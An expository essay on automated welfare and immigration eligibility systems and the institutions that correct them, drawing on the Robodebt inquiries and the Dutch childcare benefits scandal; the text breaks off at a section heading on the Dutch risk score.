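# Automated eligibility systems and the power to correct them: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and immigration screening

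## What an eligibility system decides and what it takes to correct one

An eligibility system is software that uses calculations, scores or categories to determine whether people qualify for a benefit, a permission or a legal status. Welfare agencies use such systems to set payments and look for fraud, and immigration authorities use them to screen applications. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal have become standard examples of serious failure. Robodebt raised debts against welfare recipients by income averaging, which means dividing a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights and assuming they earned that amount in each one. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Both failures went on for years before anyone with authority stopped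 them. Whether more capable AI would make such failures easier or harder to correct is an open question.

The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written for the Dutch parliament by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes how the Dutch tax authority paid and checked childcare benefits. Parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year, and the authority paid an advance to nearly everyone who applied, with hardly any checks. The checks that could lead to a repayment demand came later. From 2011, a risk-classification model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications selected those that looked suspect. The applicant's citizenship was one of its many indicators. Parents under scrutiny had to prove the hours of care and the payment of their own share of the cost.

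Suppose a parent had received an advance of €30,000 for the year, a sum the Commission reports for some families, and could document everything except €500 of costs. The debt is the advance minus the allowance due. Since the state covered only part of the cost of care, a proportionate reading of the law would leave a debt of less than €500. The tax authority instead read the law to mean that if proof was incomplete, no allowance was due for the whole year. That rule is trivial to code, and it makes the debt €30,000. The authority could reclaim allowances in the same way going back five years.

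Formally, the tax authority decided each case, but the model strongly influenced whose papers the authority examined, and the rule determined the amount. An output is a de facto decision when it settles a case in practice, even though the law or an official formally decides it. The rule was the agency's interpretation of a statute, not a programming mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

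### Four kinds of system

The simplest eligibility system is a fixed-rule calculator, which applies a formula that people wrote in advance to recorded facts such as income, age and household size. People make the decisions when they write the formula, and perhaps when an official signs off on the result. An official with hundreds of files has little time to redo the calculation and may have no authority to depart from it, so the result normally stands. People with the same facts get the same answer, which is an advantage if the formula is right but means that any error in it affects all of them.

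Data matching compares two agencies' records and treats a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. In principle, the mismatch only opens an inquiry, and an official decides after hearing from the person. But records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one agency uses yearly figures and the other fortnightly ones, or when an employer has misspelled a name. If the agency asks the person for an explanation and raises a debt when none arrives, the debt rests on the mismatch alone. The burden of proof, which would otherwise fall on the agency, then shifts to the person, who must show that the system is wrong.

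A risk score is a number or colour that ranks a case by its estimated likelihood of error or fraud, and it determines whom the agency checks. Officially, it does not decide eligibility, because a caseworker still reviews the file. How well this safeguard protects people depends on the consequences of a check. In the Dutch system, a parent could lose a year's allowance over a missing bank statement, while a parent with equally untidy papers whom the model did not select could keep the money, so being selected could itself cause much of the harm. Scores also produce false positives, people wrongly flagged as ineligible, in error or fraudulent. If officials in the past suspected foreigners too readily, a model trained on their decisions will tend to flag foreigners too readily as well. The Venice Commission therefore advised agencies to examine training data for old bias before using it, which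 De Visser (2022) calls sensible in *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice*.

A triage tool sorts cases into queues for lighter or heavier scrutiny before an official sees them. It may use a risk score or a list of rules, such as one that puts every applicant of a certain nationality in the queue for heavier scrutiny. An official still grants or refuses each visa. But two identical applications can get different decisions if officials in one queue have a few minutes per file and expect to approve, while those in the other have orders to look for problems.

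Real systems often combine methods. Robodebt combined data matching with a calculator, and the Dutch authority combined a risk score with its all-or-nothing rule. This makes it easy for an agency to say, truthfully, that no single component made the decision. The law can help it do so, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similar effects. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that in some of the cases where the article permits such decisions, it gives people a right to human intervention and a right to contest the result. The word "solely" allows an agency to argue that an official's signature takes a case outside the article, however little the official did before signing.

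### Eligibility as a question of membership

The case for treating eligibility decisions and their correction as more than office procedure goes back to the British sociologist T. H. Marshall. His *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays* (1950) divided citizenship into civil, political and social rights. Civil rights protect individual freedom, and political rights give people a share in power, chiefly through the vote. Social rights range from a modicum of economic welfare to the right "to share to the full in the social heritage". Marshall thought people might accept class inequalities if they were equal as citizens, and by his time that equality included social rights.

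Marshall also saw that the rules that control access to a right matter as much as the right itself. Means tests, and the old laws on which parish had to support which pauper, helped to decide "to what extent rights recognised in principle could be enjoyed in practice". Eligibility systems do the same. Marshall's harshest example is the English Poor Law after 1834, under which the state met the claims of the poor "only if the claimants ceased to be citizens in any true sense". Paupers gave up their liberty in the workhouse and, until 1918, lost any political rights they had.

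Michael Walzer argues in *Membership*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, that a community must decide who belongs to it before it can distribute money or offices, so membership is the first good it distributes. That decision determines whom the community taxes and to whom it allocates everything else. People who are members nowhere can still buy and sell, but they are "cut off from the communal provision of security and welfare" and always liable to expulsion. Walzer defends the right of existing members to choose whom they admit, within limits. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* list three such limits: a state may not expel non-members who already live on its territory, it owes the needy some land, wealth or (if they are related to its people) admission, and it must offer full membership to guest workers, who are members in all but name.

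Walzer's argument applies most directly to visas, residence permits and lists of citizens, where the system's output concerns admission. Marshall's applies to benefit claimants, who already belong and whose membership consists partly in what they can claim. Neither argument gives much support to a tourist whom a triage tool wrongly delays. A resident whom a system removes from a list of citizens has the most at stake, because she loses membership, the good on which the others depend.

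A wrong debt that the agency fixes within a week seems to be an administrative error rather than a form of exclusion. Banks and tax offices often send out wrong bills, and the people who get them keep their vote, their passport and their right to sue. This argument is much less convincing when the person cannot get the error fixed.

A person who challenges a decision may fail partly because the burden of proof is reversed. Dutch parents had to produce records going back years. They could complain only by phoning a call centre, and it seems that from 2013 staff had internal instructions not to help them. Marshall counted the right to justice among civil rights and described it as the right to defend all one's other rights on equal terms. A parent who has to disprove a claim that nobody will explain to her cannot defend her rights on equal terms.

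Officials may also stop believing her. According to parliamentary findings cited by the Venice Commission, the tax authority held 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, and the label was unjustified in 94% of these cases. The figure shows how lightly the authority gave out the label, but not that 94% of these people were innocent, because it includes cases in which the authority had merely failed to record its reason properly or to tell the parents. One anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients it dealt with were "bad". When it investigated a childminding centre, it stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents and found no fraud.

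Unlike Marshall's paupers, these parents did not lose the vote, so "exclusion" only partly fits their case. Still, claimants lose more than money when officials presume they are dishonest and will not hear them. How serious that loss is depends a good deal on whether anyone else can make the agency listen.

### Countervailing power

For an eligibility system, countervailing power means any person or body that can make the deciding agency stop or change course and is either outside the agency's control or willing to defy it. A court or a parliament can do this, as can an official inside the agency whose refusal to carry on forces a change.

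The term "countervailing power" comes from *American Capitalism*, a 1952 book by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, and the chapter that defines it is reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Galbraith argued that in markets with a few large firms, a powerful firm is kept in check by strong customers, suppliers or unions, rather than by competitors as economists had expected. His clearest case is American steel, where people still worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week in the early 1920s. The individual worker could neither move away nor do without a job, and in his account the companies' power brought the steelworkers' union into being. He thought countervailing power generates itself in this way because a firm's market power gives the people on the other side both a need to organise and a reward for doing so, which is a share of the firm's gains. He granted that it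 sometimes fails to appear.

Galbraith was writing about private firms, and his idea fits public agencies less well. Claimants have the need, since, like the steelworker, they cannot go elsewhere. But they mostly lack the reward, because an agency has no monopoly profit to share and a claimant who wins gets only what the law had already promised. Galbraith explained the weakness of farm unions in the United States in a similar way, arguing that most farmers had no market power and so no gains from it for a union to seek.

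By that reasoning, opposition to a welfare agency will probably not develop on its own. States have to create it by giving courts, ombudsmen and parliaments some power over agencies, and those bodies then have to use that power. The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission why "power and countervailing power worked insufficiently" in the childcare case. The courts had the power to intervene, but De Visser writes that they "largely acquiesced in the executive's understanding of the law".

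### The four steps of correction

To correct an error, someone has to notice it, someone has to prove it, someone with authority has to stop it, and the agency has to repay or reinstate the people it harmed. Different people may take each step, and years can pass between them. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo, but the practice continued. The highest administrative court changed its reading of the law in October 2019, and parliament did not see the full memo until December 2020. The Ombudsman had recommended compensation in 2017, but the government left parents to apply for it themselves.

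Agencies can block the early steps without meaning to. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, on American state governments that gave people no notice of an automated decision, explained it inadequately or did not tell them how to appeal. People who aren't notified may not know there is anything to contest, and without an adequate explanation they have little basis for proving a decision wrong. Those who consider suing then face the cost, the time and their own ignorance of their rights. Marshall had already identified the cost of litigation as the main barrier to using civil rights.

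Even a successful appeal may leave the system as it was. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian ethics framework for AI, which included "contestability", the ability to challenge a decision, among its principles. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. An appeal of this kind corrects one person's decision, but the same formula still applies to the next claimant, who has to start a new appeal. The exception is a test case, one person's lawsuit that settles a question for many. But a test case can also confirm the rule it challenges. Some Dutch parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed and the highest court confirmed the all-or-nothing rule.

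It also matters who hears the appeal. Guidance on the EU regulation suggests that the right to contest amounts to an internal review by the body that made the decision. That may be enough to fix a mistyped income, but it is not countervailing power, because the reviewer answers to the agency. Computer scientists use an even narrower notion called recourse, which is a person's ability to get a different output by changing something about herself, such as her savings. Recourse presupposes that the first output was correct, so it doesn't help someone whose data were wrong.

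### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have standard terms for the first step, noticing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress can oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Magazinnik's MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process* gives the examples of reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, all of which cost money. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies. It gives them access to information and standing to sue, and makes it easier for them to act together.

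McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms to patrols because they want to be re-elected. Patrolling means spending effort on matters that no voter has raised. Alarms bring in real grievances that a politician can claim credit for addressing, and other people do most of the work of finding them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are more accountable than they look. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who doubted this and held that expert officials mislead legislators so systematically that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Magazinnik also teaches a later objection by the political scientist Rachel Potter, that agencies move first and can set up procedures to suit themselves.

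Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, is hard to apply to eligibility systems. People have to know about an error to complain, and an applicant in the slow queue may never learn that there is a fast one. Each complainant also sees only one file. A Dutch parent could say that her own papers were in order, but she could hardly show that the model treated foreigners differently, because that takes data on everybody. It was the Data Protection Authority that reported, in July 2020, that the risk assessment had relied on discriminatory data on citizenship. Potter's objection also applies with some force, since the agency writes the letters and runs the call centre through which people must complain. An agency that already presumes fraud can also dismiss complaints as what cheats would say. Patrols avoid many of these problems, but they need funding even in years when nothing seems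 to be wrong.

Different kinds of evidence are useful for understanding different aspects of how correction works. An official inquiry with access to internal papers can reconstruct who knew what and when, though usually for one disaster and after the fact. The Venice Commission stated that it could not establish causal links in the Dutch case. Watchdogs can examine systems that are still running, within the limits of their powers. Court files make internal documents public, but only in disputes that somebody could afford to bring. Statistical audits measure how often a system errs and against whom, if the agency hands over the data. Comparisons across many cases can suggest which kinds of pressure tend to precede a system's withdrawal, but they miss errors that nobody discovered. Experiments can isolate one cause, such as whether a reviewer defers to a score, usually under much simpler conditions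 than those in a benefits office.

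## The Robodebt inquiries in Australia

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Government lawyers, benefits staff, claimants and tribunal members had each identified its central fault long before it ended. Official records show in unusual detail why the scheme continued. The fullest account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which was led by the former judge Catherine Holmes and could compel witnesses and documents. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme and ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for social security policy and law.

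### From a year's pay to a debt

Each case began with the annual pay a person's employers had reported to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided that sum evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported and wrote to invite them to prove otherwise. If they sent no proof, it demanded repayment of any benefit they would not have received on the inferred income.

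In a simplified example with invented figures, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. On the averaged figure, she should have received A$450 less (half of A$900) in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, so the scheme calculates a debt of A$5,850 even though she owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty, which would be another A$585.

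The average is also A$1,000 too low for the fortnights in which she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not offset the other. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report to the Royal Commission, points out that averaging fails for students in particular, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

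In practice, Human Services often averaged income over the employment period the employer reported, rather than the whole year. If the woman's employer had reported her 13 fortnights correctly, she would have had no debt. But according to the Royal Commission passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the reported dates might not match the time she had worked. Under the scheme, she had to check the dates herself and object if they were wrong.

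Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. To claim money back, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular past fortnight. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, explains that nobody can establish this from an annual figure. The Act did allow averaging in specific circumstances. Human Services officials relied on one of these provisions in an internal paper of June 2014, but the Royal Commission called this "a complete misunderstanding" of the provision's effect. The penalty was lawful only if the person had failed to report a change in income, which an average could not prove either.

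Centrelink had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the person agreed that it reflected what they had earned. Compliance officers had examined the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt dropped that inquiry and instead required recipients to prove they did not owe the money. It also went back about five years, so people had to document earnings from a time when nobody had told them to keep payslips.

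### Legal advice before the launch

Social Services had the first opportunity to stop the scheme. Its officials reacted badly when Human Services described the idea at informal meetings in October 2014, and its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by "smoothing" annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The officials who received this advice understood it despite its cautious wording. In January 2015 one of them emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, and advised strongly against the proposal. Wilson later agreed in evidence that the legal advice described in the email was "unequivocal".

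Human Services also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. *FOI 2024 026*, a freedom of information release by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, contains a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for other agencies. The summary records a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts that Human Services calculated by averaging differed from those it calculated with the older manual method. We cannot tell from this figure how large the differences were or how many of the debts were too high.

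Human Services responded by changing its description of the plan. It removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging", and any mention of the need for new legislation, from a draft brief to the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison. Social Services put its legal concerns back in, and the version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 stated that the plan required a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March again left out averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it.

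The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager central to the drafting, had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal obstacle had disappeared. Cabinet could have rejected the scheme or sent it to parliament as a bill, but most of its members had no way of knowing about the obstacle.

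Another warning came from a pilot in mid-2015, in which Human Services tried to contact 2,600 recipients in two phases. About 60% did not respond. Since the scheme averaged the income of people who did not respond, the Royal Commission reasoned that at full scale about 60% of planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but Withnell decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell heard the results some other way.

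### Staff, claimants and journalists

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed in 2015 that the new process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with more senior managers. Her concerns did not reach the minister. Throughout 2016 senior managers briefed him on record numbers of reviews and on the savings, but not on staff concerns.

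The online version of the scheme went live in July 2016, and by December the press was reporting many complaints. In January 2017 another Centrelink worker, speaking anonymously, told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. Alan Tudge, the minister then responsible for Human Services, dictated a reply within 15 minutes that did not address incorrect debts. The whistleblower's fuller account listed specific faults, such as income counted twice because the system had misidentified an employer. It also described an instruction that prevented staff from checking a result against evidence the person had already supplied. Human Services publicly dismissed the claims but added a manual check to the system, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were right.

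Much of the public argument concerned the scheme's error rate. Human Services had announced that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. Neither figure measures error, because the 80% includes every false debt that averaging produced, including those of people who never replied. The proportion of people wrongly accused could therefore have been far higher than 20%. The department could have estimated it by checking a sample of finished cases against payslips, much as it had compared the two methods in 2014.

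Cassandra Goldie, chief executive of the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, objected to the scheme's basic flaws, averaging and the reversed burden of proof. Tudge acted on some of her complaints about how the system worked in practice but did nothing about those two. The government also countered its critics in the media, and ministerial staff and officials used personal details of recipients who had complained publicly. The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of such information an abuse of power. This treatment gave others a reason not to complain. Oversight that depends on complaints, which McCubbins and Schwartz call the "fire alarm" model, works less well when the agency can deter people from complaining by publicly punishing those who do.

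By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families identified the scheme as a factor. A death sometimes led to a review of the person's file, but neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole.

In response to the outcry, Human Services suspended averaging between February and August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review, and it renamed the programme. In January the department's acting secretary had asked for legal advice on averaging, and officials had drafted some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell then told them to stop, out of concern that the advice might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman.

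### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. The office began investigating Robodebt in early 2017 and asked, among other things, whether the scheme complied with legislation, a question the Department of Social Services already had an answer to in its files.

Wilson and two colleagues met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Within days the department asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion. The new opinion held that averaging was lawful as a last resort, when a person had failed to provide better information, but even then the method had to prove the debt. The Royal Commission found that the opinion was wrong, that the lawyer most likely knew this, and that she had written it under pressure.

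On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. A Social Services official drafted a reply that attached both opinions, but the Royal Commission found that Wilson decided to hold back the earlier one. Human Services, however, had given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned legislative change. The office asked Social Services to explain it. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and said that Human Services had taken Social Services' concerns into account in 2015 and adjusted the process. That was false, because the process still used averaging in the way the 2014 advice had warned about.

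The Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice for about five weeks before it published its report in April. It accepted the explanation and gave substantial weight to a letter from the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, assuring it that the scheme complied with the law. Pratt did not know of the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any advice existed. The deliberate deception worked, but the office also relied on the agencies it was investigating for a legal judgment that it could have sought from an independent barrister. The Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office as well as the departments, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

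The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy, but the Royal Commission read the report more narrowly. It thought that the report left concerns about the scheme's fundamental features unanswered, and that a later briefing for a new minister attributed things to the report that were not in it. The investigation might have ended Robodebt, but both departments cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, and it became one of the scheme's main defences. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, Human Services replied that it was using the best evidence available.

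Campbell had also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in early 2017 to help with the scheme's problems. Its staff had almost finished a critical report, but the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided the department should not receive it.

### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed each decision afresh. Unlike the Ombudsman, the tribunal could overturn a debt, and from 2016 onward it often did. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because Human Services had calculated it by averaging. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions relevant to whether it was lawful.

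Claimants won on this point in 79% of the 545 cases. One can't apply that percentage to all Robodebt debts, since people with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal. But even if the cases were not typical, they showed that the department had a legal problem, particularly once a tribunal member had explained it. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal part-time, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not supply enough evidence to calculate a debt. He ruled the same way four more times that year.

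The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* defines the tribunal's two tiers as the first and second stages of review. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Second-tier decisions were public, but a case reached that tier only on appeal. A claimant who had won had no reason to appeal, so the government could keep the reasoning in a ruling against it unpublished by accepting the loss of that one debt and not appealing.

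Human Services appealed neither Carney's rulings nor the similar ones that followed, and it kept averaging incomes. Each ruling bound the department only in that case, and later claimants could not look it up and cite it. Some lawyers could see the pattern from their own files. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme survived several inquiries and many losses at the tribunal's first tier. If Human Services had thought Carney was wrong, the obvious step would have been to appeal, which would have produced a public answer by the end of 2017.

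The rulings reached people inside the department who could have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, sent summaries to the chief counsel in April and May 2017. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported from the hearings that Bundy admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling. She also accepted that the failure to appeal amounted to an admission that it was correct. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks attacked the scheme's legality at a conference, and the chief counsel emailed a summary that evening to Campbell, who took no action on it.

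Carney's term at the tribunal ended in September 2017 and the government did not renew it. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney has said that he was pleased in hindsight, because he could speak openly. In April 2018 he published an article on the scheme, which had more effect inside government than his five rulings. Officials at Social Services read it and sought outside legal advice. In August the law firm Clayton Utz sent them a draft opinion that the scheme's use of averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finalise it, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

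The new secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, had meanwhile asked the chief counsel more than once whether the programme was lawful. The chief counsel assured her that it was, and the Royal Commission found no reasonable basis for that assurance. A new agency head who had no part in designing a system is about as well placed as any insider to correct it. But Leon depended on a lawyer who, after warning her that the programme was unlawful, would have had to explain why that warning had not come a year earlier.

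Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal with these failures. The Commission proposed that the departments identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions with important legal conclusions. The Ombudsman has since issued guidance, *Commonwealth Ombudsman's Learning from merits review*, that urges every agency subject to such appeals to learn from them.

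### Test cases and the end of averaging

Litigation in the Federal Court, where proceedings are public, finally led the government to act. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in 2019. The first was for Madeleine Masterton. After she sued, Human Services recalculated her debt and dropped it, which meant the case might end without a ruling on averaging. The second was for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt.

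During the litigation, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser on such questions, for his opinion. In September 2019 he advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month it consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

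The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits the Federal Court with ending the scheme. This is only partly true, because the government had already announced the change when the court made its orders, and the judge did not have to resolve a contested argument. The Solicitor-General's conclusion was not new, since Social Services' own lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014 and Clayton Utz had reached a similar view in 2018. The 2019 advice probably had more effect because it was final, it came from an officer whom no department could easily overrule, and the government would have had to defend averaging before a judge without a good legal argument.

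Katherine Prygodicz and others brought a class action in 2019 on behalf of everyone affected, alleging that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. The government later agreed to cancel every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, then settled the case in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

### Refunds, settlements and compensation

Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, and Human Services later added further years. Estimates of the number of people harmed depend on who is counted. The government that took office in 2022 spoke of more than 500,000 victims. According to the Royal Commission, about 381,000 people received refunds totalling A$746 million, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and debts totalling A$1.751 billion were written off.

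The first class action settlement added A$112 million, which group members received in September 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that these payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. They did not compensate for distress, illness or other consequences of being pursued for a false debt. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) adds that the amount increased with the sum repaid and the wait for a refund, so someone who had resisted paying for years could receive little despite having suffered a good deal.

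In 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought leave to appeal against the first settlement. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they argued that the group had settled without access to important evidence that emerged only at the Royal Commission. Without admitting liability, the government agreed to pay up to another A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme.

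A judge approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so it probably counts the refunds as part of the write-offs. If so, most of that cost is money the government had no right to demand.

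Split equally, A$475 million would give each claimant A$3,800, but the litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, takes its commission out of the total. It sought A$71.25 million, which the court halved. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder was challenging that decision.

Claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payments proposed in the notice were A$750 to A$1,750 for people from whom the government had recovered money on an averaged debt that was wholly invalid or too high. Others could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they could show further loss. Claimants who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness, but need medical evidence that the debt materially contributed to it. Close relatives of people who died can claim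 under a separate category if the death caused them a psychiatric illness.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the administrator expected to make fixed payments between that month and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. The people with the worst injuries may therefore not be paid until 13 years after the scheme began. People had to register by May 2026, and 125,000 did, about a third of the number who had received refunds. The government could use its own records to identify and refund the people it had wrongly charged, but compensation for harm again required them to come forward and, for the larger sums, to prove a case.

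AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported the government's plan to exempt the payments from tax and welfare income tests. The law excluding the payments from the income tests received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, compensation for a false accusation about income could have reduced a claimant's benefit.

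### Findings against individual officials

The Royal Commission resulted from the change of government at the 2022 election. The Labor Party had promised an inquiry before the vote and set it up that August. The commission's report appeared in July 2023 with a sealed chapter that referred people to other bodies for investigation. Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, which reported the chapter's eventual release, lists the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and a legal professional body among the recipients of those referrals.

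The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people in Operation Myrtleford and interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 it published its conclusion that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, whom it cleared of corrupt conduct, were Morrison, Campbell, Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino, and senior Social Services official Catherine Halbert.

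The Royal Commission made findings about what people knew and did, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether their conduct met the definition of corruption in its own statute. Officials can fail badly at their jobs, or stay silent when they should have spoken, without being corrupt in that sense. Even the anti-corruption commission's two adverse findings will not lead to prosecutions. It decided on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil case, and key admissions it obtained are not admissible in a criminal trial. Without them, it judged the evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt and did not refer either person to prosecutors.

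It made no recommendations of its own, on the ground that the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's proposals on Cabinet submissions and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to repeat the deceptions of 2015 and 2017. They would have done less about the tribunal rulings, because the problem there did not depend on deception.

### Was Robodebt a failure of technology?

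Paul Henman, an Australian scholar of digital government, has argued that the Robodebt software did what officials had designed it to do, and that the fault lay in the policy and in the people who defended it.

The scheme's first year supports Henman. From July 2015 until the online system went live a year later, Human Services ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases, and this had already sharply increased the use of averaging. The legal advice and the 95% result predate even the manual version. Better software would not have solved the basic problem. Many different patterns of work add up to the same annual income, so no program can work out a person's fortnightly earnings from the annual total. Someone has to obtain the payslips, and Human Services chose to put that work on recipients even though it had the legal power to get them from employers.

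But automation contributed to the scale of the harm. Human Services had previously reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each financial year. Robodebt's first three years of data contained about 289,000 possible overpayments a year, more than 14 times as many, and the projected savings depended on handling most of them online with little or no staff involvement. An officer working through a file can notice that somebody was a student or had lost a job, but the scheme's designers saw that work mainly as a cost. Some of the whistleblower's complaints, such as the double-counted employers, were also about ordinary software faults.

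Much of the automation did not work, which complicates this objection. The Royal Commission called the online component "an abject failure", and the government had to bring in many temporary and contract workers to handle the phone calls. It kept the scheme going anyway. The prospect of cheap automation had made mass averaging attractive to a government looking for savings, and once the savings were in the budget, officials were prepared to do much of the work by hand.

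Henman is therefore right about the cause of the false debts but understates how much automation increased their number. The argument also applies to human review, a common remedy. In 2017 Human Services added a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The false debts continued for more than two years because staff carrying out that step still had to accept an average as proof.

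## The inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Australian government gave up income averaging when it would have had to defend the method in open court. Dutch parents did get their cases heard, but for about eight years the highest administrative court mostly ruled against them. Four practices harmed parents, and only one of them, the risk score, was software, although people often call the affair an algorithm scandal. Officials also treated all the clients of a suspect childminding centre as probable fraudsters. They interpreted the law as requiring a parent with a small gap in her paperwork to lose the whole year's allowance. And they labelled parents as malicious or grossly negligent, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan.

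The fullest account is the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. The inquiry's terms of reference excluded the risk score, which the Data Protection Authority had already investigated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the Authority's findings to explain how the software worked.

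### A score that counted citizenship

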